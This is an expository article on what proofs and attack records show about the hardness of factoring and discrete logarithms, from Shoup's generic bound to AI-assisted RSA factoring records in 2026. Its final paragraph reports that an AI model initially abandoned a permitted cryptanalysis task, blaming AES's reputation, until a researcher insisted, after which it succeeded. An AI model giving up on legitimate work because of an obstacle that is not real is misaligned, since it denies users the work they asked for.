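No general proof of hardness exists, but theorists have proved many weaker statements. Some cover only a restricted kind of algorithm. Others are reductions, which show that one problem is hard if another is. People often cite both kinds as proofs of security without mentioning the restriction or assumption.

### The lower bound for generic algorithms

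The strongest of these theorems needs no unproven assumption but covers only generic algorithms, which can combine group elements but can't exploit how they are written. V. I. Nechaev proved a version in 1994 for algorithms that can only combine elements and test whether two are equal. Shoup (1997), in *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems*, extended it to algorithms that also receive a unique string of bits as a label for each element and can store and sort the labels. In a group with a prime number p of elements, such an algorithm finds a random discrete logarithm with probability at most about m²/p after m group operations.

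The proof treats the labels as random strings and counts collisions. The algorithm starts with the labels of g and gˣ and has to find x. It can only combine elements it already has, so every new element has the form g^(ax+b) for some a and b that the algorithm can track. A new label is random and contains no information about x, so the algorithm makes real progress only when two different expressions ax + b give the same label. In a group of 11 elements, for example, if 3x + 5 and x + 9 give the same label, then 2x = 4 and x = 2. Two different expressions agree for at most one of the p possible values of x, so they collide with probability at most 1/p. After m operations there are about m²/2 pairs of elements, so the probability that any pair has collided is at most about m²/2p. Without a collision, the algorithm can do little better than guess.

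For a 256-bit elliptic curve, p is about 2²⁵⁶. An attacker who performs 2¹⁰⁰ group operations therefore succeeds with probability at most about 2²⁰⁰/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻⁵⁶, or one in 70 million billion. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, this attempt would take about 40,000 years. A good chance of success requires around 2¹²⁸ operations, as does the best published attack on well-chosen curves. Shoup proved the same bound for an eavesdropper who wants the shared Diffie-Hellman secret but not the exponents.

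### What the generic bound leaves out

All groups with the same prime number of elements have the same structure and differ only in the notation for their elements, so whether discrete logarithms are hard in a particular group depends entirely on the notation. Shoup's theorem covers only generic algorithms, which don't use the notation. It therefore holds even for the remainders modulo p under addition, where discrete logarithms are easy to compute by division, because a generic algorithm can't do that division.

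The lower bound for generic algorithms doesn't cover index-calculus methods, which attack remainders under multiplication by splitting them into small primes. Shoup wrote that the results have "no bearing" on these methods. For a 2048-bit prime whose remainders contain a group of prime order near 2²⁰⁴⁷, a generic algorithm needs about 2¹⁰²³ operations to find a logarithm in that group. The discrete-logarithm version of the number field sieve, an index-calculus method, needs about 2¹¹⁷, approximately the same as for factoring.

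Theorists have since proved a subexponential lower bound for a broad class of index-calculus algorithms, which can use the factorization of integers into small primes but are otherwise generic. This bound covers more of the known attacks, but it would not apply to an attack that used some further property of integers.

The bound looks more relevant to elliptic curves because Shoup knew of only generic attacks on them. His statement was too broad even in 1997, since a 1993 method transferred the problem on some special curves to a finite field. Within about two years of Shoup's paper, several researchers also published a polynomial-time attack on curves modulo p that have exactly p points. Designers now avoid both types of curve. Some observers inferred a further weakness from the official warnings of December 2026. If it is real and can be exploited without a quantum computer, it too must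 depend on how points are written.

A proof in the generic model can even lead to a false conclusion about a real system. Anyone can turn a valid signature in ECDSA, a standard elliptic-curve scheme, into a second valid signature on the same message by changing a sign, because a point and its inverse have the same x-coordinate. One proof in the model implied that nobody could do this, because the model's random labels don't have this symmetry.

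The restriction to classical algorithms also matters, because Shor's quantum algorithm is generic and needs a number of group operations proportional to the logarithm of the group's size (Hhan, Yamakawa and Yun, 2023). For a 256-bit curve, that means hundreds or thousands of operations instead of 2¹²⁸.

### Factoring and breaking RSA

In 1979 Michael Rabin described an encryption scheme, similar to RSA, that is provably as hard to break as factoring. The sender squares the message modulo n, and the owner of the key, who knows the prime factors of n, takes a square root. Suppose someone has a program that finds square roots modulo 2773. They pick 100 at random, square it to get the remainder 1681, and give only 1681 to the program. The four square roots of 1681 are 41, 100, 2673 and 2732. The program's answer doesn't depend on which root the person started from, so half the time it returns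 41 or 2732. If it returns 41, the difference 100 − 41 = 59 is one of the primes, and 2732 reveals the factors just as quickly. If it returns 100 or 2673, the person tries another number.

The security of Rabin's system therefore depends on a single assumption, that factoring is hard. By the same argument, an attacker who can get the owner to return square roots of chosen numbers can factor n, so practical versions have to prevent this.

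The argument fails for RSA because every remainder has exactly one root for a valid public exponent. A person who encrypts 920 with the small key and gives the result, 948, to an RSA-breaking program gets back 920, which they already knew. Whether some other argument works has been an open question since 1977, and two well-known papers on it have titles that seem to contradict each other.

Boneh and Venkatesan (1998), in *Breaking RSA May Not Be Equivalent to Factoring*, studied reductions that would use an RSA-breaking program to factor n. They considered small public exponents, such as 3, and reductions that do only arithmetic modulo n. They showed that if such a reduction calls the program only a few times, it can be converted into an algorithm that factors n without the program. A proof of equivalence along these lines would therefore have to contain a fast factoring algorithm. The result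 limits what people can prove about RSA, but Boneh and Venkatesan stress that it doesn't point to any weakness in RSA.

Aggarwal and Maurer (2009), in *Breaking RSA Generically is Equivalent to Factoring*, restricted the attack instead of the reduction. They considered attacks that only add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo n and test whether two results are equal. They proved that any efficient attack of this kind that breaks RSA can be turned into an efficient factoring algorithm. The two theorems are compatible, and neither settles the question for programs that can also inspect the digits of a number.

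The Jacobi symbol shows how much the restriction matters. This quantity depends on whether a number is a square modulo each prime factor of n, and ordinary programs compute it almost instantly without knowing the factors. Yet an algorithm limited to Aggarwal and Maurer's operations could compute it efficiently only if factoring were easy. A problem can therefore be as hard as factoring in their model but easy for an ordinary program.

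The theorem is also weak at real key sizes. Aggarwal and Maurer's formula converts a reliable attack with L steps into a factoring algorithm with about L⁴ steps, ignoring constants. For a 2048-bit key, an attack with 2⁴⁰ steps would yield a factoring algorithm with 2¹⁶⁰ steps, much slower than the sieve at 2¹¹⁷. If the sieve is the best factoring method, the theorem rules out only reliable attacks that take fewer than about 2²⁹ steps, or half a second at a billion steps a second.

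There is also some evidence that breaking RSA could be easier than factoring. Aggarwal and Maurer cite work by Joux, Naccache and Thomé, who gave an attacker temporary access to a device that takes roots of numbers of a special form. After a subexponential number of queries, the attacker could compute other roots faster than any known method could factor n. This doesn't break RSA in ordinary use, because an ordinary eavesdropper has no such device.

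### Diffie-Hellman and discrete logarithms

More is known about the corresponding question for Diffie-Hellman. Anyone can combine gᵃ and gᵇ to get g^(a+b). A program that breaks Diffie-Hellman also computes g^(ab) from them, so its user can both add and multiply exponents without knowing them. In 1994 Ueli Maurer used this to do arithmetic on an auxiliary elliptic curve, starting from a point that has the unknown exponent x as a coordinate. If the number of points on that curve has only small prime factors, the discrete logarithm problem there splits into small problems, and their solutions give x.

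This reduction needs a suitable auxiliary curve for each group. Nobody has proved that one always exists, but in 2004 Muzereau, Smart and Vercauteren found such curves for most of the elliptic-curve groups in a common standard. Maurer and Stefan Wolf had analysed the reduction more fully in 1999, and Aggarwal and Maurer consider the Diffie-Hellman question solved "to a large extent". Where the reduction applies, Diffie-Hellman is secure against eavesdroppers if discrete logarithms are hard enough, but their hardness is still an assumption.

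The reduction also needs a program that almost always solves the Diffie-Hellman problem correctly. Without a further argument, a program that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could make Diffie-Hellman insecure even if discrete logarithms were hard. Running the program repeatedly doesn't obviously help, because there is no general way to recognize the right answer. Shoup solved this problem with an efficient method for turning an occasionally correct program into a reliable one.

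For discrete logarithms, unreliable programs are easier to deal with. Multiplying gˣ by gˢ for a random s turns any instance into a random one, a property called random self-reducibility. A program that solves one random instance in a thousand can therefore find any logarithm in the group after about a thousand attempts on average, and one exponentiation checks each answer. Either every logarithm in a group is feasible to find or almost none is, so if an elliptic curve is weak, every key on it is weak. A failed attack on randomly chosen logarithms is thus evidence about the whole group, though not about other groups.

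RSA is also randomly self-reducible for a single key, because multiplying an encrypted message by sᵉ for a random s turns it into a random encrypted message. But no known reduction turns an attack on one n into an attack on another. A factoring method could work on one key in a million and fail on the rest, and tests on a few challenge numbers could easily miss it. Random self-reducibility replaces the assumption that most logarithms in a group are hard with the weaker assumption that some are, but it doesn't prove either one.

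### One closed route to factoring

Another kind of theorem shows that a specific approach fails. The binary digits of any whole number give a polynomial whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Seal Back Door to Breaking RSA Encryption* gives the example of 15, which is 1111 in binary and becomes x³ + x² + x + 1. This factors as (x² + 1)(x + 1), and setting x = 2 gives 15 = 5 × 3. Computers can factor such polynomials in polynomial time, so RSA would be useless if factoring the polynomial usually revealed the factors of the number.

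The method fails when the polynomial is irreducible, meaning that it isn't a product of two shorter polynomials with integer coefficients. For example, the small RSA key 2773 is 101011010101 in binary, which gives the irreducible polynomial x¹¹ + x⁹ + x⁷ + x⁶ + x⁴ + x² + 1. Breuillard and Varjú (2018), in *Irreducibility of Random Polynomials of Large Degree*, showed that the probability that a random polynomial of this kind is irreducible approaches 1 as its degree d grows. The probability that it factors is about √(2/(πd)), or 1.8% for a 2048-bit number. Nearly all of these exceptions have the factor x + 1, which equals 3 at x = 2, so they come from multiples of 3, which nobody uses as RSA keys.

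Quanta Magazine didn't mention that Breuillard and Varjú's theorem depended on an unproven condition, a version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function in a certain strip lie on the strip's central line. The zeta function encodes how the primes are distributed. Number fields, which extend the fractions by roots of polynomials, have their own zeta functions, called Dedekind zeta functions. Breuillard and Varjú assumed the same statement for the Dedekind zeta functions of the fields that arise from roots of polynomials with coefficients 0 and 1.

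That condition was still open in early December 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the Lean proof passed his checks and that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. This result does not meet the condition, which concerns Dedekind zeta functions, although mathematicians often call both statements the "generalized Riemann hypothesis". On 29 November, Axiom Math, in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), proved the Dedekind statement for fields whose defining polynomials have only real roots and for one related family. The typical field that Breuillard and Varjú need is in neither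 group, because long polynomials with coefficients 0 and 1 have mostly non-real roots. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, described the statement for all number fields as unproved on 1 December.

The irreducibility theorem no longer needs the condition. *The Odlyzko-Poonen Conjecture on Irreducibility of Random Polynomials* (Kogler, 2026) gives an unconditional proof, which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found in September and also formalized in Lean. Breuillard and Varjú had also proved a version with a weaker error bound that requires only that no zeros lie very close to 1. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Cureton and Thorner, 2026) establishes a zero-free region that meets this requirement for sufficiently long polynomials.

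A theorem about nearly all odd numbers need not hold for RSA keys, because only about one odd 2048-bit number in a few million is a product of two 1024-bit primes. Kogler largely resolves this problem with an explicit bound. At most a fraction 2⁻²⁰⁹ of polynomials of degree 2047 split into two factors that both change when the order of their coefficients is reversed. Even if all these polynomials corresponded to RSA keys, they would account for less than 2⁻¹⁸⁵ of all 2048-bit RSA keys. For polynomials with a factor whose coefficients read the same in both directions, the general bound contains constants that Kogler doesn't calculate, so it gives no figure for 2048 bits.

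The theorem rules out only this shortcut. The number field sieve also writes n as the value of a polynomial, but it works when the polynomial is irreducible, so the theorem doesn't affect it.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers also use reductions to analyse complete systems. They define what an attacker may do and what counts as success, then prove that any successful attack would solve a problem such as factoring. They call a system with such a proof "provably secure". Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes criticized this practice in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which first appeared in 2004. They objected to the word "proof" because outsiders take it to mean that a system can't be broken, and they preferred the term "reductionist argument".

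They also complained that many reductions are too loose to give any assurance about real keys. One example is a signature scheme that hashes a message to a number modulo n and then applies the private RSA exponent. Suppose a forger takes 2⁸⁰ steps, including 2⁶⁰ hash computations. The original reduction loses a factor equal to the number of hashes, so it turns the forger into an attack on RSA that takes about 2¹⁴⁰ steps. The sieve breaks a 2048-bit key in 2¹¹⁷ steps, so the proof doesn't rule out the forger. In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron published a better proof, whose loss depends on how many signatures the owner issues. With 2³⁰ signatures, the attack takes about 2¹¹⁰ steps, which would beat the sieve, so the new proof gives some assurance at this key size.

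Both proofs treat the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is. Koblitz and Menezes objected to relying on such idealizations and pointed out that published proofs can contain mistakes. One such mistake concerned OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA that Bellare and Rogaway introduced in 1994. Cryptographers believed for years that a proof covered attackers who can have other messages decrypted, until Shoup found a gap in the argument in 2001. Other researchers soon repaired it for RSA, but with a looser reduction.

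Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that people's misreading of proofs is no reason to give up rigorous analysis. Other defenders emphasized that a proof forces designers to say exactly which attacks they have considered. Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack is good evidence for this. It decrypted messages that had been prepared for RSA by an older method that had no security proof, using about a million queries to a server and no factoring. A reduction that covered attackers who can make such queries would have ruled out the attack, provided that RSA itself was secure.

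Critics rightly say that a loose or idealized proof shouldn't determine a key size by itself, though systems without proofs have often failed in avoidable ways, as defenders point out. The dispute is about how well a system uses the hard problem it is built on, so neither side's argument is evidence of how hard factoring and discrete logarithms are.

### How far these theorems should move a credence

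A theorem that excludes one class of attacks removes only the probability that a person had assigned to that class. Suppose someone who has never heard of Shoup's theorem thinks there is a 10% chance that a practical classical attack on the curve P-256 exists, and assigns a fifth of that chance to generic methods. Learning of the theorem removes two of the ten percentage points and leaves 8 out of 98, or about 8.2%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.8. For discrete logarithms modulo a prime, the ratio should be closer to 1, because specialists have known for decades that the best attacks there aren't generic. A specialist's estimate needs no such adjustment, because the specialist has almost certainly taken the theorem into account already.

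The irreducibility theorem justifies an even smaller change in credence. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians and cryptographers had long suspected that the polynomial method wouldn't work. If someone had a 10% credence in a practical factoring attack and assigned a thousandth of that to the polynomial method, the theorem would lower their credence to 9.99%.

Reductions limit how far two credences can differ. Suppose a person gives 5% to a practical factoring attack and 8% to a practical attack on RSA of any kind. A tight proof that the two problems are equivalent would require these numbers to be equal, but it wouldn't determine which should change. The person might lower the 8% because attacks that avoid factoring no longer seem possible, or raise the 5% because every idea for breaking RSA would now also be an idea for factoring. Aggarwal and Maurer's theorem justifies only a small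 change to either number, since it covers only restricted attacks and its reduction is very loose at real key sizes. A security proof for a complete system can greatly raise confidence in the system's design, but it shouldn't change the 5% for factoring.

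## The record of attacks on factoring and discrete logarithms

Theorems rule out only certain kinds of attack, so most of the evidence that factoring and discrete logarithms are hard comes from attempts to solve them. One of the oldest public tests began in August 1977, when Martin Gardner described RSA in *Scientific American*. His column included a message encrypted with a 129-digit product of two primes, now known as RSA-129, and RSA's inventors offered $100 to the first person to decrypt it. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years.

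In April 1994, less than 17 years after the challenge was published, Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors. About 600 volunteers had run a program on some 1,600 computers for eight months. The decrypted message was "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

### What the 1977 estimate got wrong

The figure of 40 quadrillion years was far too high even by the standards of 1977. Rivest and colleagues wrote in their paper that the best method they knew needed about exp(√(ln n · ln ln n)) operations to factor n. For RSA-129 this is 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take about 19,000 years at the paper's rate of one operation per microsecond, so the published figure was two trillion times too high.

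Even the figure of 19,000 years was misleading, because it was based on one computer of fixed speed. By 1994 computers were much faster, and hundreds of people could share the work over the internet.

The estimate in operations was far more accurate. The volunteers used about 5,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is the work of a machine that executes a million instructions a second for a year. This is 1.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions, about a quarter of what the formula gives. The match is partly luck, since the formula ignores constant factors and one operation on a 129-digit number takes many instructions. Still, the inventors were right that the computers of 1977 could not factor RSA-129, and they had a good idea of how quickly the work grows with the length of the number.

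### How factoring methods improved

The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981. Trial division looks for a divisor directly, but a sieve collects many numbers that split into small primes and combines them to expose the factors. Number theorists describe the running times of such methods with the notation

L[a, c] = exp(c · (ln n)^a · (ln ln n)^(1−a)).

L[a, c] is polynomial in the length of n when a = 0 and exponential when a = 1, as it is for trial division. The quadratic sieve takes about L[1/2, 1] steps, the formula in the 1977 paper.

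The number field sieve lowered a to 1/3, with a running time of about L[1/3, 1.92]. John Pollard circulated the idea in 1988, and other mathematicians had extended it to integers of any form by 1993. For RSA-129, the formulas for the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve both give about 2⁵⁹ steps. At 896 bits, the quadratic sieve needs 2⁹¹ steps and the number field sieve 2⁸², and at 2048 bits they need 2¹⁴⁶ and 2¹¹⁷. The number field sieve set its first record for integers of no special form in April 1996, when it factored the 130-digit RSA-130 in a fraction of the computer time that RSA-129 had taken.

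No published method has improved much on that formula since. In 1993 Don Coppersmith found a variant that lowers the constant from 1.923 to 1.902, which reduces the count for a 2048-bit key by a factor of only about 2.4. His constant is apparently still the best published for integers of general form.

The older quadratic sieve is a good test of how well such formulas predict real computing times. Januszewski and Heinrichs (2026), in *CUDA-MPQS*, ran it entirely on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once. In July 2026 they factored RSA-155, a 512-bit number, in 701 GPU-hours. It is the largest number anyone has factored with the quadratic sieve, although another team had factored it with the number field sieve in 1999. Over seven numbers from 100 to 155 digits, the measured computing time grew as L[1/2, 1] raised to the power 1.04, very close to the theory.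 At that rate, the same program would factor RSA-129 in about five hours on one GPU. The volunteers took eight months with the same underlying method, so nearly all of the difference comes from faster hardware and better programming.

### Discrete logarithms and shorter elliptic-curve keys

Finding a discrete logarithm by trying exponents one by one takes up to p steps in a group of p elements. Daniel Shanks published a method in 1971 that takes about √p steps, and Pollard found one in 1978 that takes about as many but needs almost no memory. Both methods work in every group and match the lower bound that Shoup later proved for generic algorithms.

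Index-calculus methods compute logarithms modulo a prime much faster. Leonard Adleman published a subexponential one in 1979, with a = 1/2 in the notation above. By 1993 researchers had adapted the number field sieve to the problem, and its running time is again about L[1/3, 1.92]. Most of that work depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse it against every connection that uses the same prime. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues spent a week preparing for one widely used 512-bit prime, after which they could find any logarithm modulo that prime in about a minute.

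Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985. Miller argued that index calculus was unlikely to carry over to curves. The best public attacks on well-chosen curves are still the square-root methods, so each extra two bits of key length double the work. RSA and Diffie-Hellman modulo a prime need much longer keys, because the sieve's running time grows so slowly. US official guidance treats these key lengths as equivalent:

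| Security level in bits | RSA or Diffie-Hellman modulo a prime | Elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 2048 | 224 |
| 128 | 3072 | 256 |
| 192 | 7680 | 384 |
| 256 | 15360 | 512 |

The short keys are safe only if no better method for curves exists. If an attack on curves were as efficient as the number field sieve, it would easily break a 256-bit key, since a modern computer can break a 256-bit RSA key in minutes at most.

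Public attacks on elliptic curves have stayed close to what the square-root formula predicts. In July 2009 a team at EPFL in Lausanne computed a discrete logarithm on a 112-bit curve, using more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for about six months. In 2016 another team reached just over 117 bits on a different type of curve. A 112-bit curve takes about 2⁵⁶ steps to break. A 256-bit curve, the size in everyday use, takes about 2¹²⁸, which is 2⁷², or nearly 5 × 10²¹, times as many.

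### The records from 1994 to 2026

A new record may come from faster machines, better engineering of a known method, or new mathematics that reduces the number of operations needed. An improvement in the formula for that number matters more as keys get longer. The table gives the main reason for each advance. Its computing times are in core-years, where one core-year is one processor core running for a year, and they are only roughly comparable because cores have become faster.

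| Date | Problem | Bits | Approximate cost | Main reason for the advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | RSA-129 | 426 | 5,000 MIPS-years | Faster machines, shared by volunteers |
| April 1996 | RSA-130 | 430 | Less than RSA-129 | New mathematics |
| August 1999 | RSA-155 | 512 | 8,000 MIPS-years | Faster machines and better engineering |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 768 | 2,000 core-years | Faster machines and better engineering |
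| December 2019 | RSA-240 | 795 | 900 core-years | Better engineering |
| December 2019 | Discrete logarithm modulo a prime | 795 | 3,100 core-years | Better engineering |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 829 | 2,700 core-years | More computing time |
| September 2026 | RSA-260 | 862 | 13.5 GPU-years | Existing software moved to GPUs |
| September 2026 | RSA-896 | 896 | 30 GPU-years | Existing software moved to GPUs |
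| November 2026 | RSA-270 | 895 | – | Existing software moved to GPUs |

The names are confusing because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. As *New RSA number factored* points out, RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-260. RSA-896 and RSA-270 both have 270 digits, but RSA-896 is slightly larger, so RSA-270 did not set a size record.

By the formula, RSA-240 should be about 2.2 times harder to factor than RSA-768, but it took less than half as many core-years. Faster cores and better software had therefore reduced the core-years needed for a given factorization about fivefold in ten years. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2021), in *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field*, used the same software and hardware for both of the December 2019 records. The discrete logarithm took about 3.4 times as long as the factorization, so at equal length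 the two problems are close in difficulty in practice as well as in theory. The previous discrete-logarithm record, from 2016, was for a 768-bit prime. If nobody has yet matched the 2026 factoring records with a logarithm of similar size, the most likely explanation is that fewer people have tried.

### Graphics processors and AI help

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and said that it divided RSA-260. Anyone could check this with a single division, but the factors did not show how Lu had found them. In *What’s the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?*, Hall (2026) quoted Lu as saying he had used "good old paper and pencil", and supposed that Lu had tried primes at random. That is impossible, since there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes of that length.

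Lu had used the number field sieve. According to Januszewski and Heinrichs, he adapted CADO-NFS, a standard factoring program, for GPUs with the help of Cognition's AI agent Devin. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, adapted the same program with Claude and factored RSA-896. His paper *RSA-896* (2026) gives the factors and dates the result to 19 September. Eisele reports that the computation took ten days, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that it ran on otherwise idle GPUs. Lu factored RSA-270 in November.

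The costs also suggest no new mathematics was involved. The formula makes RSA-896 about 2.6 times harder than RSA-260, and its reported cost was 2.2 times higher. Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation. That would be roughly 8,000 core-years on the processors of 2020, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of those cores. This ratio depends heavily on the hardware and the program. In a direct comparison on RSA-150, each GPU running Januszewski and Heinrichs' version of the quadratic sieve replaced only about 40 newer cores.

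The two records set within 16 days left the record slightly below its earlier trend. Between 1994 and 2020, it rose by an average of about 15.5 bits a year. At that pace it would have reached about 930 bits by September 2026, compared with the 896 that Weis achieved. The two records looked like a sudden acceleration partly because there had been none for six years. However, the effort involved did change, because AI agents took over much of the programming. Since 30 GPU-years is also a small amount of computing for a large AI company, the next few records may come quickly.

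### From 896 to 2048 bits

The number field sieve formula gives a rough idea of how far a 2048-bit key is from the record. For an 896-bit number, ln n is about 621 and ln ln n is about 6.43, so the exponent is

1.923 × 621^(1/3) × 6.43^(2/3) ≈ 56.7.

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to a power of 2, about 2⁸². The same calculation for 2048 bits gives an exponent of 81.0, or about 2¹¹⁷ operations. Before rounding, the two exponents of 2 differ by 35.0, so the larger key needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much work. The anonymous record-tracking website *Is RSA broken?* multiplies this ratio by Weis's 30 GPU-years and gets about 10¹² GPU-years, which is a million years of work for a million such GPUs.

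This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. *The Number Field Sieve* (Thomé 2022) gives the constant in the exponent as 1.923 plus a correction that shrinks to zero as n grows, and nobody knows exactly how large the correction is at 2048 bits. If it made the growth in the exponent 10% larger or smaller, the ratio would change by a factor of about 11. A fixed overhead matters less because it cancels out of the ratio, so the usual estimate of 74 bits of security for RSA-260 is compatible with the 80 bits from the bare formula.

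The formula also leaves out limits on memory and communication between machines. The sieve ends by solving an enormous system of linear equations, which is difficult to divide among machines. For a 2048-bit number, this stage would need far more memory than any record computation so far has used, so factoring the number could well be harder than estimated.

Better hardware and software narrow the gap, but closing it would take 35 doublings of performance, or 70 years at one doubling every two years. The records have followed the formula closely, so they are a good basis for this kind of forecast, but not for predicting when somebody will find a faster method. A method with a = 1/4 instead of 1/3 and the same constant would need only about 2⁷⁵ operations at 2048 bits, if the formula held at that size. That is roughly a hundredth of the 2⁸² operations that the sieve formula gives for RSA-896.

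### Cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys

Keys of 1024 bits, which standards bodies have phased out but some old systems still use, are much closer to the record. By the formula, they are about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, which suggests about 900 GPU-years, or a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs, the most Weis had. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two papers on more efficient ways to attack such keys.

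The first paper is about forging a signature without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes the original experiment, which another group had carried out in September. DeepMind, with cryptographers from the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria, repeated it on the same key. Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026) reports that the repeat used 391 core-years of computation, down from 1,380. It took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, compared with five months for the original. Two AI agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments, and nobody had to debug the code by hand. Most of the reduction in computation came from this engineering.

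The attack requires unusual access to the owner's device, which must sign about four billion numbers of the attacker's choice before the attacker decides what to forge. Joux, Naccache and Thomé had considered this kind of access in theory. The September group had used a real security module, but DeepMind used a software imitation of one and a test case whose answer it already knew. The attack does not apply to a device that computes the hash of each message itself, and it never reveals the private key.

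DeepMind also estimated that a new version of the method would be about 1,600 times faster than the old one for signatures on a common type of 32-byte hash, but it has not tested this on keys of realistic size. According to TechSpot, the September technique also lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses. This is consistent with the summary by Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, because an attack can require less computation than before and still be far from feasible.

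The second paper is about factoring many 1024-bit keys at once. Coppersmith showed in 1993 that part of the work of factoring one number can be reused for others of similar size. DeepMind's version would need about as much computation to prepare as breaking one key, and each key after that would take about one-thirtieth of the computation needed to break it alone. Breaking a hundred keys would then take a little over four times as much computation as breaking one. The mathematics is new, though it refines an old idea. Nobody has implemented it yet, and DeepMind derived the factor of 30 from a mathematical model.

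Antipov also reports DeepMind's estimate that factoring a single 1024-bit key directly would take 500,000 to a million core-years. Scaling up the computing time for RSA-250 with the formula gives about 550,000 core-years. The two teams' estimates therefore agree, and both imply that a government or a large technology company could factor a 1024-bit key today if it chose to spend the money.

### The Google proofs and why people misread them

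*A New Provable Factoring Algorithm* (2014) explains that the fastest factoring methods in practice have long lacked complete proofs of their running times. The running-time formula for the number field sieve assumes that certain numbers split into small primes about as often as random numbers of the same size. Decades of factoring records support this assumption, but theorists list methods with proven running times separately.

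In 1992 Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance proved a running-time bound of L[1/2, 1] for a factoring method that makes random choices. For deterministic methods, which make no random choices, the best proved bound in early October 2026 was about n^(1/5), or 2⁴¹⁰ steps for a 2048-bit number. On 29 October, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, used Lean to prove that a deterministic method can factor in subexponential time. For every whole number k, its running time on b-bit numbers is at most a constant times 2^(b/k). The constant depends on k and may be huge, so the theorem gives no useful bound for 2048-bit numbers.

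On 25 November, Google published six papers by Cogentic, a system of AI agents, including two on factoring. According to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, the first proves a bound with a = 1/3, without unproven assumptions, for a randomised method that never gives a wrong answer. This bound is in the same class as the number field sieve's. The second paper proves a subexponential bound for a deterministic method. 杨 calls it the first of its kind, but Rousseau's theorem came out four weeks earlier.

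In an earlier partial result from 2018, Jonathan Lee and Ramarathnam Venkatesan proved how long a randomized version of the sieve takes to find the pairs of squares it needs. They did not prove that those pairs always reveal the factors. The rigorous constant of 2.77 in *RSA numbers and factoring* probably comes from this work.

Google's first bound is L[1/3, 105], which for a 2048-bit key is about 2⁶³⁸², far more than the 2¹⁰²⁴ for trial division. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, mentions an independent calculation that the method becomes competitive at around 60 trillion bits. At that length, Google's bound falls below the 1992 bound. Google's bound never falls below the formula for the number field sieve, which has the same form and a much smaller constant.

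Some people nevertheless took the papers as evidence that AI had broken RSA. The papers appeared amid rumours of a factoring breakthrough, and a "proven subexponential algorithm" for factoring sounds like a new attack to readers who don't know that the sieve was already subexponential. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, who wrote that the papers "didn't break anything". He pointed out that recommended key lengths are already based on the sieve's estimated speed.

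An attacker gains nothing from a proof that the sieve is as fast as everyone had assumed. The proof could have mattered only to someone who hoped the sieve would be slower on large keys than the formula predicts. A third Google paper improved the proved bound for discrete logarithms, but only in fields of small characteristic, which cryptographers had abandoned after much faster attacks appeared in 2013.

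## How much the failure of attacks shows

The main reason to doubt that a method much faster than the number field sieve exists is that people have looked for one and failed. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Able people have searched for a practical attack on factoring or discrete logarithms.
2. If one existed, they would probably have found it.
3. If they had found it, they would have told everyone else.
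4. Nobody knows of one.
5. So there probably isn't one.

The strength of failed attacks as evidence that factoring and discrete logarithms are hard depends on how thoroughly people have looked for attacks and whether those who find one disclose it. Similarly, a clear medical scan is reassuring only if the scanner usually detects the disease.

### Whether able people have searched

Nobody has counted the people who have seriously tried to find a better factoring method. The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks too few people have tried, even for RSA, for anyone to be absolutely certain that no good attacks remain (Cryptography Engineering blog, 2026).

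A problem's reputation for hardness can also discourage people from looking for attacks. In 2026 Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to improve the known attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. The first runs found nothing, which the model's output attributed to AES being the most-studied cipher of its kind. The model looked for new ideas only after a researcher kept insisting. It then made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven of its ten rounds, at least 200 times faster, though the attack is still far too slow to use. Graduate students choosing a topic may well be put off by the same kind of reputation. If everyone considers a problem hopeless, a year without a successful attack is weak evidence that the problem is hard.

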